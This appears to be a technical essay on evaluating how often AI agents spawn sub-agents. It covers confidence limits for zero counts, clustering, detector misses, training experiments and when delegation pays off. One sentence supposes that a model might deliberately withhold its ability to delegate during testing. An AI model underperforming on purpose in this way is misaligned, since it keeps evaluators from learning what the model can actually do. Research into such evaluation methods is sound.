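Suppose an agent delegates in each run with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The chance that a single run contains no delegation is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs contain none is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 runs, this chance is about one in a million if the agent delegates half the time, and 12 percent if it delegates a tenth of the time. Somewhere between those two rates, the chance is exactly 5 percent. By convention, statisticians treat rates above that point as implausible. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, find the point for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They set the chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

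(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the one-sided 95 percent upper limit. Taking logarithms gives an approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a death. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form −ln(α)/*n* for other levels of confidence, where α is the accepted chance of error. A 99 percent limit is therefore about 4.6/*n*.

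| Runs with delegation | Upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 0 of 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 0 of 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

A single run without sub-agents is very little evidence, since an agent that delegates in nine runs out of ten could still produce it. Twenty such runs rule out frequent delegation but not occasional delegation.

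After 100 runs without delegation, the rate that fits the data best is zero, and the upper limit of 2.95 percent is the highest rate the data reasonably allow. Treating that limit as an estimate can mislead even when it seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening test for rare metabolic disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives when the newborn daughter of one of the authors tested positive. The rule-of-three limit was higher than the authors' own best estimate of the false-positive rate, so using it as the rate lowered her calculated chance of having the disorder from 5.3 percent to 1.8 percent.

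Similarly, an operator who wants to know how much delegation to prepare for can reasonably use the upper limit, but it is a poor baseline for judging a new prompt. If the agent delegates in 3 of 20 runs (15 percent) after a hint, subtracting a baseline of 13.9 percent would leave an increase of only 1.1 percentage points.

### Why methods give slightly different limits

AI evaluators typically calculate error bars with a formula based on the normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this formula fails when the count is zero. The standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate, so a count of zero gives an error bar of zero width, which would imply complete certainty even after only five runs.

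Methods that work for a count of zero give slightly different upper limits. For 0 of 100, the one-sided limit is 2.95 percent, the two-sided exact limit is 3.6 percent, and the two-sided Wilson limit is 3.7 percent.

The first two differ because they divide the 5 percent chance of error differently. The usual two-sided interval, which *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) discusses, allows 2.5 percent for each end. For a zero count, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). Thulin (2013) gives this formula in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. The lower end is already at zero, so its 2.5 percent goes unused. The one-sided limit puts all 5 percent at the upper end, which suits the question of how high the rate could be.

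The Wilson interval is an approximation, and for a zero count its upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it because, in their simulated evaluations, it contained the true value about as often as it should. OverclaimBench uses it for its error bars. Exact intervals guarantee at least 95 percent coverage, but Thulin shows that this guarantee makes them wider on average. At 0 of 100, the choice makes almost no difference, and the evaluator only needs to name the method and use the same one for every condition.

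If the true rate were above any of these limits, a count of zero would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. To get a probability for the rate itself, the evaluator needs a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before seeing the data.

Winkler and colleagues show that a zero count makes the estimated rate unusually sensitive to the prior, even among priors meant to express no opinion. If all rates from 0 to 100 percent start out equally likely, then after a count of 0 out of 20 there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 13.3 percent. The Jeffreys prior, which is just as standard but puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent, lowers that limit to 9.0 percent. Winkler and colleagues prefer to base the prior on what people already know. They object that both of these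 priors put half the probability on rates above 50 percent, which is absurd for a rare side effect. It is less absurd for delegation, since several models in OverclaimBench delegated in more than half of their runs.

### Repeated runs on a few tasks

The calculation so far treats the 100 runs as independent evidence. But OverclaimBench ran each model 20 times on each of five tasks, and an agent that doesn't delegate on one attempt at a task may well not delegate on the next for the same reason. How much this weakens the limit depends on the claim it is meant to support.

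The limit of 2.95 percent still holds for the average rate across those five tasks, because differences between tasks make a zero less likely for a given average. An agent that delegates in 25 percent of its runs on one task and never on the other four averages 5 percent, and its chance of not delegating in any of the 100 runs is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for an agent with a rate of 5 percent on every task. The limit for any single task is 13.9 percent, because only that task's 20 runs count.

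A claim about file reviews in general is much weaker, because it rests on only five of them. Survey researchers face the same problem when they visit a few villages and question many families in each. Bilukha (2008), in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

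Design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. ρ is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if all runs on a task turn out the same way. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

With 20 runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so 100 runs provide about as much information as 15 independent runs. Using 15 in the formula for the upper limit gives 18 percent, six times the original figure. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* also recommends using the effective sample size in trials with no treatment failures, where it adjusts for patients who left early. If the correlation were 1, there would be five independent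 results, one per task, and the limit would be 45 percent.

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from the zeros. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, explain that when a survey finds no cases, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. The center, a US agency, then uses the actual sample size and has an official review the result. Using the actual sample size would be far too optimistic for an agent evaluation with five tasks. The correction for clustered questions that Miller recommends doesn't help either, because it also gives a standard error of zero when every result is zero.

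The correlation therefore has to be estimated from runs in which some delegation occurred. Grok 4.6 delegated in five runs of OverclaimBench's proof review and nowhere else, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. At that value, 100 runs give as much information as 20 independent runs, and the upper limit on the delegation rate of another agent that never delegated would be 13.9 percent. Five delegating runs by one model are weak evidence, but they suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for the correlation.

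The figure of 18 percent is also rough because the design effect describes variance, not the chance that every run comes out the same. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit depends on how delegation rates vary across tasks:

- If they vary smoothly (following a beta distribution), it is about 10 percent.
- If the agent delegates in 44 percent of its runs on some tasks and never on the rest, it is about 20 percent.

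Grok's results look more like the second pattern. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running 100 unrelated tasks once each. A count of zero then supports an upper limit of 2.95 percent for tasks of that kind.

### Delegations that the detector missed

When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A thorough search matters just as much when counting how often an agent uses sub-agents.

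If a detector catches a share *d* of the runs that contain delegation, an agent that delegates at rate *p* will appear to delegate at rate *dp*. The upper limit applies to the apparent rate, so the evaluator has to divide it by *d* to get the limit on the true rate. If the detector catches 80 percent, the limit for 0 of 100 rises from 2.95 to 3.7 percent, and the limit for clustered runs rises from 18 to 23 percent. If it catches 10 percent, the limit is almost 30 percent even for 100 independent runs.

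Positive controls test how often the detector misses sub-agents, and the same formula gives an upper limit on that miss rate. The detector in OverclaimBench's companion experiment found sub-agents in all 600 runs that required them, so it probably misses fewer than 0.5 percent of such runs. After only 20 successful controls, it could still be missing up to 13.9 percent. Dividing by the worst-case detection rate, 0.861, would raise a 13.9 percent limit on sub-agent use to 16.2 percent. This is more pessimistic than a 95 percent limit should be, because it assumes that the detection rate and the rate of sub-agent use are both at their worst. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this objection to combining rule-of-three limits.

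A positive control tests the detector only on the kind of delegation the control contains, which in OverclaimBench was calls to spawn tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count of 0 out of 40 would give an upper limit of 7.2 percent if the detector were perfect. But its harness had no positive control, so *d* is unknown and the limit isn't reliable.

### How many runs to plan

Before an experiment, an evaluator can use the same arithmetic to choose the number of runs. The chance of seeing at least one delegation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make that chance at least *c*, the number of runs has to be at least:

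*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| True delegation rate | Runs for a 90% chance of seeing one | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

If a detector catches 80 percent of the runs in which the agent delegates, a true delegation rate of 10 percent will look like 8 percent, and the number of runs needed to rule out that rate rises from 22 to 28. Clustering among the runs raises the number further.

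The last column also gives the number of runs without delegation needed to bring the upper limit down to each rate. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) calls this design a zero-acceptance experiment, the standard way to check animal facilities for disease. Researchers test a fixed number of animals and accept that infection is rare only if none is infected. Carter and Woolson apply the idea to cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients receive cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 percent.

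This design often fails to confirm a true claim. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), an event with a true rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of not occurring in 299 trials. If an agent delegates at that rate, an evaluator trying to show that it delegates in fewer than 1 percent of runs would see at least one delegation more than three-quarters of the time. A single delegation in 299 runs would still give an upper limit of about 1.6 percent. But the agent has a good chance of passing only if its true rate is far below the limit the evaluator hopes to establish.

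### Comparing a zero with another count

Suppose an agent delegates in none of 20 runs under the original prompt and in one of 20 with a hint added to the prompt. That one delegation shows that the agent can start a sub-agent under the new prompt. It doesn't show that the hint made a difference, because an agent that delegates in 5 percent of runs under either prompt has a 36 percent chance of not delegating in any of the first 20.

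Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the prompt had no effect. Each delegating run would then be about equally likely to fall under either prompt, so the chance that all *k* fall under the new one is roughly (1/2)ᵏ. With 20 runs per prompt, the exact two-sided *p* is 0.11 for four delegating runs and 0.047 for five. With 100 runs per prompt, it is 0.059 for five and 0.029 for six. An evaluator with a zero on one side therefore needs five or six delegating runs on the other to get *p* below 0.05, whatever the size of the experiment. A larger experiment makes those runs more likely to occur. The test applies only to the tasks in the experiment, so a claim about other tasks requires counting tasks instead of runs, as the sign test does.

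Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor substitute for the test. The two-sided exact intervals, 0 to 16.8 percent for 0 of 20 and 8.7 to 49.1 percent for 5 of 20, overlap widely even though the test finds a difference. The ratio showing how many times more often the agent delegated can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites research showing that valid inference about such ratios is possible but delicate in small samples. The difference, 25 percentage points here, is easier to report and understand.

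A zero can also look like an improvement on a rate that was already low. Winkler and colleagues discuss a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays, which caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A replacement caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent, so the replacement could still have caused serious reactions 12 times as often as the old one. The old one would also have had a 78 percent chance of causing none in 167 patients. Similarly, if an agent delegates in 1 percent of runs, an evaluator who adds a ban on sub-agents to its prompt will probably see no delegation in 20 runs, whether or not the ban works.

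If both prompts give 0 of 20, the hint could still have an effect that the experiment missed. The rate could be near zero under the original prompt and as high as 13.9 percent after the hint. Pooling the runs into 0 of 40 lowers the limit to 7.2 percent, but it assumes the hint made no difference, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

### What the artifact predicted

If the original zero was a prompting artifact, some other reasonable wording should produce delegation. A second zero counts against that explanation only as far as the explanation predicted a visible change under the wording tested. The likelihood ratio measures how far. It divides the chance of the result under one explanation by its chance under the other:

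Likelihood ratio = ((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁))ⁿ

Here *p*₁ is the delegation rate that the new prompt would produce if the original wording was the obstacle, and *p*₀ is the rate if the agent hardly ever delegates under either prompt. Suppose the agent delegates in 0 of 20 runs after a hint. If its true rate is *p*₀ and *p*₀ is 2 percent, the chance of that result is 67 percent.

| Rate predicted if the wording was the obstacle | Chance of 0 of 20 | Ratio in favor of a 2% rate |
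|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | about 700,000 to 1 |
| 25% | 0.3% | about 210 to 1 |
| 10% | 12% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 5% | 36% | 1.9 to 1 |

The same 20 runs practically refute the claim that the hint would make the agent delegate half the time, but they are only weak evidence against the claim that it would make the agent delegate occasionally. The odds after the experiment are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An evaluator who was 75 percent sure that the wording was the obstacle, and expected the agent to delegate in 10 percent of runs without that obstacle, should still be about 35 percent sure.

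More runs can distinguish between the two lower rates, 2 and 10 percent. If the runs are independent, finding no sub-agent use in 100 runs favors 2 percent over 10 percent by about 5,000 to 1. But if those runs are only as informative as 15 independent runs because they repeat five tasks, the ratio falls to about 3.6 to 1, which is lower than 20 independent runs would give.

A prediction that the agent would delegate "more" under another prompt is harder to refute than one that gives a rate, because it sets no value for *p*₁ and the evaluator has to average over the possible values. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, 0 of 20 favors the 2 percent rate by 14 to 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the ratio is only 5.3 to 1. It would therefore help to write down the expected rate before the experiment, and results from other models can suggest one. If Opus 5 without Claude Code's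 delegation instruction would behave like Sonnet 5, which delegated in 61 percent of its neutral runs, 20 runs without a sub-agent would be almost impossible. If it would behave like Grok 4.6, which delegated in 5 percent, that result would not be surprising.

The prediction also has to be about the specific change the evaluator made. If a model still doesn't delegate after the prompt permits it, that is weak evidence about prompts in general, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in *DMAIC-Bench* showed. Opus 5 could be an extreme case. Suppose the evaluator leaves Claude Code's reported rule against unrequested delegation in place and adds a remark that sub-agents are useful for large reviews. Because the remark isn't a request, an obedient model would keep working alone, and so would a model with no inclination to delegate. Both explanations then predict the same rate of delegation, so the likelihood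 ratio is 1 and would still be 1 after a thousand more runs without a sub-agent.

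## Telling unwillingness from inability

If an agent still starts no sub-agents after an evaluator has tried several reasonable prompts, it may be unwilling or unable to delegate. "Unwilling" here means that the model has a weak tendency to delegate and implies nothing about its motives. Requiring the agent to delegate shows whether a sub-agent starts but not whether it helps, so an evaluator needs several tests to find out whether the model could delegate competently.

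### Four skills

A run from *SearchSwarm* shows what competent delegation involves. The question gave seven clues about an Australian motorway. The main agent sorted the clues into three groups and sent each group to a sub-agent with its own brief. All three reports pointed to the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The main agent noticed that a clue about the builders didn't quite fit, so it sent two more sub-agents to check before answering.

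To use sub-agents, the agent had to make valid calls, choose what to hand over, write adequate briefs and combine the results. An evaluator can test each skill separately by doing the other three parts of the work itself.

| Skill | How to test it alone | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Making a valid call | Supply a sample call and a finished brief, and order the agent to delegate | The harness rejects the call |
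| Choosing what to hand over | Compare the agent's choices with a reference plan | The agent delegates the wrong parts, or delegates when it has no need to |
| Writing an adequate brief | Give identical sub-agents the agent's brief and an expert's brief for the same sub-task | The sub-agents do worse with the agent's brief |
| Combining the results | Supply correct reports, then the same reports with one planted error | The final answer is wrong, or repeats the error |

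How hard it is to make a valid call depends on the harness. Filling in a tool call is fairly easy, but in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* the main agent often has to write a working program that starts the sub-agents. A model that fails at this might still be able to use an ordinary spawn tool.

Briefs can fail because the agent doesn't know what its sub-agents can see. *SearchSwarm* reports that sub-agents with only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent has already confirmed. Its harness therefore requires each brief to explain why the sub-task matters, what the main agent already knows and which leads it has ruled out. An evaluator testing ability should state in the prompt that sub-agents start with an empty context, because otherwise a poor brief may only show that the agent didn't know this.

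### Choosing what to hand over

*MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests when agents delegate and what they hand over. The benchmark has 166 office tasks in areas such as finance, online sales and academic research. For each task, the researchers wrote a reference plan stating when to delegate, which sub-tasks to hand over and what kind of sub-agent should do each one. They judged that 89 tasks called for delegation and that a single agent could do the other 77 efficiently.

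The benchmark also scores how well an agent's sub-agents match the plan. Suppose the plan has four sub-tasks and the agent delegates five, three of which are in the plan. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and the match score is their harmonic mean, 67 percent.

In the main comparison, all eight models had specialized sub-agents, such as a financial analyst and a report writer, and a system prompt with worked examples and rules for delegating.

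| Model | Delegated when the plan called for it (%) | Delegated when it didn't (%) | Match score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2 | 93.5 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1 | 64.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.3 | 59.7 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2 | 57.1 | 47.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.1 | 50.6 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5 | 16.8 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 15.5 |

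GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 154 of the 166 tasks, though it never delegated in OverclaimBench's Codex runs. The tasks were different, and the rules and examples in the prompt encouraged delegation, so this result doesn't measure how often Sol delegates unasked. But it shows that Sol doesn't avoid sub-agents in every harness, which makes Codex's documented rule against unrequested delegation a more likely reason it never delegated there. Sol's problem on the 166 tasks was judging when to delegate, because it did so about as often when the plan didn't call for it as when it did.

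Ding and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in other setups, which helps separate willingness from judgment. With general-purpose sub-agents, it delegated on 47 percent of the tasks that called for delegation and 9 percent of those that didn't. With specialists, these rates rose to 83 and 57 percent. The gap between the two rates shrank from 38 points to 26, so the specialists made the model more willing to delegate but no better at judging when to.

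When the researchers put the reference plan in the prompt of the general-purpose setup, DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on 98 percent of the tasks that called for it and 1 percent of the others. Its match score rose from 27.1 to 92.5 percent. The model can make the calls and follow a plan, so its main weakness in that setup was choosing what to delegate. The match score compares only the kinds of work that the agent delegated, so it doesn't measure the quality of its briefs.

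A similar test would be useful for MiniMax-M3, which worked alone on about 80 percent of the tasks that called for delegation. The researchers gave the reference plan only to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results don't show whether MiniMax-M3 is unwilling to delegate or bad at seeing when it should.

It might also have had good reasons to disagree with the plans, which reflect the researchers' view that agents should work in parallel and leave exploration to sub-agents. Kimi K3 skipped about half of the recommended delegations and may have been right to skip some of them, since it was the only model that solved more tasks, took fewer steps and cost less with sub-agents than alone.

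The benchmark doesn't separately score how well an agent combines results, but its case studies contain some evidence about this. Ding and colleagues examined tasks that an agent solved alone but failed with sub-agents. In more than half of them, a sub-agent's failure carried over into the final result. A main agent that checked the sub-agents' reports might have caught some of these errors.

### Harnesses for recursive self-invocation

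Recursive self-invocation draws on the same four skills. In the recursive language model harness, the copies of the model communicate through code. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe how it works:

1. The harness stores the long input as a variable in a Python session. At first, the model sees only the question and the length of the input.
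2. The model writes code to examine parts of the input. The harness runs the code and returns up to about 20,000 characters of output.
3. The code can send any part of the input to the model with a function called `llm_query`, or send many parts at once. Each call starts with a fresh context and returns text.
4. A function called `rlm_query` goes further and starts a new copy of the whole harness, which can run its own code and make its own calls.
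5. The model combines the returned text, usually in code, and submits an answer.

In one example, a trained model had to compare how often two kinds of question appeared in a list of 6,374 questions. It split the list into batches of 20, had copies of itself label each batch, and counted the labels in code. This took 321 calls.

An evaluator measuring recursion should count only `rlm_query` calls that start a new harness, because `llm_query` returns text from a model without tools. Searching the code for `rlm_query` can overcount recursion, because the function falls back to an ordinary `llm_query` call when recursion is turned off.

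The harness's system prompt instructs the model to "act as an orchestrator, not a solver", but the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B called itself in only 43 percent of its runs on eight long-document benchmarks. None of these calls had access to tools, because the researchers didn't allow deeper recursion in that experiment.

The parent prompt in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* is closer to neutral. It lists sub-agents alongside file tools and a command line, lets the agent decide how to split the task, and contains nothing specific to the benchmark. But it includes sample code for starting sub-agents and a sentence recommending them for work that can be divided. It therefore combines three changes an evaluator would want to test separately: stating that the tool exists, suggesting when to use it, and showing an example.

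With this prompt, GPT-5 delegated in nearly all of its 199 runs on documents of up to 4 million tokens. The exact rate is unclear because the paper first reports that every run contained a program for starting sub-agents, but later describes a few runs in which the parent answered directly. These runs show that GPT-5 could write working delegation code after seeing a sample. The paper included no condition without the sample and the recommendation, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 needed them.

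### An experiment with a recursion hint

Zhang and colleagues compared instructing a model to use recursion with training it to. They made 2,000 chains of four tasks, most of them questions about very long documents. The model saw only the first task at first and had to answer it correctly within two attempts to unlock the next. It could work through the chain in one long run, or solve one task and hand the rest to a copy of itself with a fresh context.

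They tested Qwen3.8-27B and RLM-27B, a version of it that they had already trained to split up long tasks. They drew the chains from 87 tasks that RLM-27B could solve reliably and Qwen3.8-27B couldn't. Each model ran in three conditions:

- **Plain harness.** The model had no tool for handing off tasks and solved the whole chain in one run.
- **Recursion hint.** The model had a handoff tool and instructions to use it.
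- **Recursion training.** The researchers trained the model to hand off tasks, then gave it the tool without the instructions.

| Model | Condition | All four tasks solved (%) | First task solved (%) | Handoffs per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLM-27B | Plain harness | 55.2 | 95.7 | none possible |
| RLM-27B | Recursion hint | 47.2 | 83.2 | 2.06 |
| RLM-27B | Recursion training | 77.5 | 94.3 | 2.63 |
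| Qwen3.8-27B | Plain harness | 19.3 | 62.2 | none possible |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Recursion hint | 12.4 | 61.7 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Recursion training | 9.9 | 67.7 | 0.93 |

The hint did produce recursion, and it failed only in that scores went down. It described a mandatory protocol and told the model to pass on the remaining tasks instead of solving them itself. A model could hand off the rest of a chain each time it solved one of the first three tasks. With the hint, RLM-27B made about as many handoffs as it had opportunities, and Qwen3.8-27B made 96 percent as many as it had opportunities. Both models could make valid calls before any recursion training.

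Much of the hint's harm to RLM-27B came on the first task, before any handoff to a copy. The model solved that task in 96 percent of chains with the plain harness but only 83 percent with the hint, perhaps because the long protocol distracted it. Among chains that got past the first task, it completed 58 percent with the plain harness and 57 percent with the hint. This comparison is rough, because the hint affected which chains got that far, but it suggests that the instructions did more harm than the recursion.

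To train recursion, the researchers had RLM-27B solve chains of simple invented tasks, such as adding up entries in a ledger. They added scripted steps that handed the remaining tasks to a new copy of the model, then fine-tuned both models on the results. RLM-27B then solved 77.5 percent of the real chains. It solves 97.5 percent of single tasks, so equally reliable copies would complete about 90 percent of chains (0.975⁴).

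The same training taught Qwen3.8-27B to hand off tasks unasked, so an evaluator who counted only handoffs would have called it a success. But the model completed fewer chains than before, probably because its copies weren't good enough at the tasks themselves. At its success rate of 57.7 percent on single tasks, four copies in a row would all succeed only about 11 percent of the time, ignoring second attempts.

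The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of disposition. First, the plain harness had no handoff tool, so the lack of recursion there doesn't show what the models would choose. Testing that would require a fourth condition, with the tool but no instructions or training. Second, the trained models also received a line showing their progress, and each copy had 20 turns instead of 80. The lower turn limit could have hurt Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged about 32 turns per copy with the hint.

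### Training models to delegate

Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-research model, never delegated under *SearchSwarm*'s strongly worded prompt. It began to delegate after the researchers fine-tuned it on recorded runs in which models had delegated and reached the right answer. After fine-tuning, more than 70 percent of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, were calls to sub-agents, and the model's score rose from 43.4 to 68.1.

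The trained model also seems to have learned to check its sub-agents' reports. On another benchmark, 26 percent of the main agent's tool calls opened web pages and only 11 percent were new searches. The researchers say this is because the main agent often followed links that its sub-agents had cited.

Not all of the improvement came from delegation, because training also made the model better at research without sub-agents. With the sub-agent tool turned off, the trained model scored 52.0 on 200 of the questions, compared with 43.5 for the original.

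The researchers conclude that delegation "does not emerge from the harness alone and requires explicit training". That goes further than their evidence, because DeepSeek V3.2 delegated in the same harness without this training, and they don't report testing whether Tongyi DeepResearch would delegate when told to.

Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts instead of having it imitate recorded ones. They trained every agent in the tree at once, including the sub-agents. For an agent working on task *X*, the reward is:

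*R* = *s*(*X*) + λ × (average of *s* over the sub-tasks it delegated)

Here *s* measures success from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task alone gets a reward of 1. An agent that solves its task and delegates four sub-tasks, three of which succeed, gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Because the bonus depends on the sub-tasks' average success, an agent can't increase its reward just by starting more sub-agents. But an agent that delegates gets a higher reward than one that does equally well alone, so a high delegation rate after such training partly reflects the bonus.

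The researchers used the bonus for questions about long transcripts, but not for a crafting game in which agents make items from other items. The untrained model could already solve a few of the game's tasks using some recursion. The researchers trained it on medium-difficulty tasks with at most six levels of recursion. Across their experiments, the trained agents solved much harder tasks than those in training, delegated up to ten levels deep, and finished up to 2.5 times as fast as a single agent.

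Reinforcement learning without a bonus can also reduce delegation. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on short tasks, its average score on the long-document benchmarks rose from 15.3 to 22.3. The share of runs in which it called itself at least once fell from 49.5 to 35.8 percent, because it learned to solve more of the tasks with ordinary code.

### When training works and a prompt doesn't

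If a model starts delegating only after training, that is evidence that the prompts alone didn't cause its earlier failure to delegate, though an untried prompt might still have worked. Delegation after training doesn't show that the model already had the skill, because training can create a skill as well as reveal one.

The best way to tell unwillingness from inability is to test the model's skills before training. RLM-27B already handed off tasks when told to, so its recursion training didn't have to teach it to make the call. The training made it do so habitually, without a long set of instructions. We have no such evidence for Tongyi DeepResearch. Its training runs demonstrated every step from the call to the final answer, so it could have learned any of the four skills from them.

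The training method is another clue. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behavior a model already shows occasionally, since there is no delegation to reward if the model never delegates. If it gets a model to delegate, the model probably already had at least a weak ability to do so. Imitation can add behavior the model never showed.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3.8-27B. They created RLM-27B by training the model on demonstrations that followed solution plans devised by Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the share of runs with a sub-agent call from 43 to 97 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of synthetic tasks, without the plans, raised it only to 45 percent. Much of RLM-27B's skill at choosing what to delegate may therefore have come from Opus 5.5.

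A model that deliberately withheld its ability to delegate could also show no response to prompts.

Whether training reveals a skill or creates it may not matter much for a safety assessment of an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the model can train it. RLM-27B's recursion training took only 100 steps. An evaluator can report separately what such a model does as released and what it can do after modest training.

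## When working alone is the better choice

A model that can delegate well may still be right to work alone. Sub-agents use extra tokens, and the main agent has to brief them and combine their results. Whether delegation is worth the extra tokens and work depends on the task, so an evaluator who finds that an agent never delegated should ask what it would have gained by delegating before counting this as a failure.

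### What dividing the work saves

At every step, a model processes the whole conversation so far, which makes the later steps of a long run expensive. *When to Use Subagents* gives a formula for this cost. If step *i* adds *cᵢ* tokens to the conversation, a single agent that takes *T* steps processes this much history:

Context cost = the sum, over every step *t* from 1 to *T*, of (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₜ*₋₁)

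With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the main agent rereads 4.95 million tokens in total. Suppose it hands the last 50 steps to a sub-agent that needs only one earlier result. Each agent then rereads 1.225 million tokens from its own steps, and rereading the one result at each of the sub-agent's 50 steps adds 0.05 million, for a total of 2.5 million. But if the second half depends on all 50 earlier steps, copying them into the sub-agent's context adds 2.5 million, which brings the total back to 4.95 million. Delegation then saves no tokens, and the main agent still has to write a brief.

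The paper describes this difference with a graph of the agent's steps. An arrow joins an earlier step to a later one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later action clearly worse. An arrow is a "bridge edge" if removing it would split the graph in two, and the work on either side of it can go to separate agents. The agent has to guess where the bridge edges are, because the full graph exists only once the work is done. The formula also doesn't account for the summaries that many harnesses make to shorten long conversations, so it probably overstates the savings.

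To test the idea, the researchers compared a single agent in Codex with three existing methods for dividing work among agents. They also tested their own method, SAIGE, which starts a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. The table gives the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
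| NL2Repo (building Python libraries) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three existing methods did worse than the single agent on both coding benchmarks, but most did better than it on research and everyday tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that each step in coding tends to depend on many earlier ones, while research and everyday tasks have more bridge edges.

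The everyday tasks are also good evidence that delegation can be worthwhile. SAIGE scored 18 points higher than the single agent on them while processing about as many input tokens (185 million versus 189 million). It still beat the single agent when it used two, three, five or six agents instead of its usual four, so the choice of four doesn't explain the gain.

### Singularity-Bench's sub-agent experiment

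*Singularity-Bench* tested delegation on a coding task that is hard to divide. An agent has 12 hours and four GPUs to build server software for GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter language model. The finished server handles recorded requests from coding agents for 15 minutes, and its score is the income it would earn per GPU-hour at fixed prices. SGLang, a server built by human engineers, scores $8.18.

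In the benchmark's main runs, every agent worked alone. The researchers reran this task using GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with the built-in sub-agent tools switched on. Neither model started a sub-agent. The researchers then added a section to the prompt that required at least five sub-agent tasks, with no limit on tokens or cost.

| Agent | Income alone | API cost alone | Income with required sub-agents | API cost with required sub-agents |
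|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (maximum reasoning effort) | $9.70 | $42.78 | $2.09 | $69.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high reasoning effort) | $7.31 | $55.83 | $10.32 | $101.63 |

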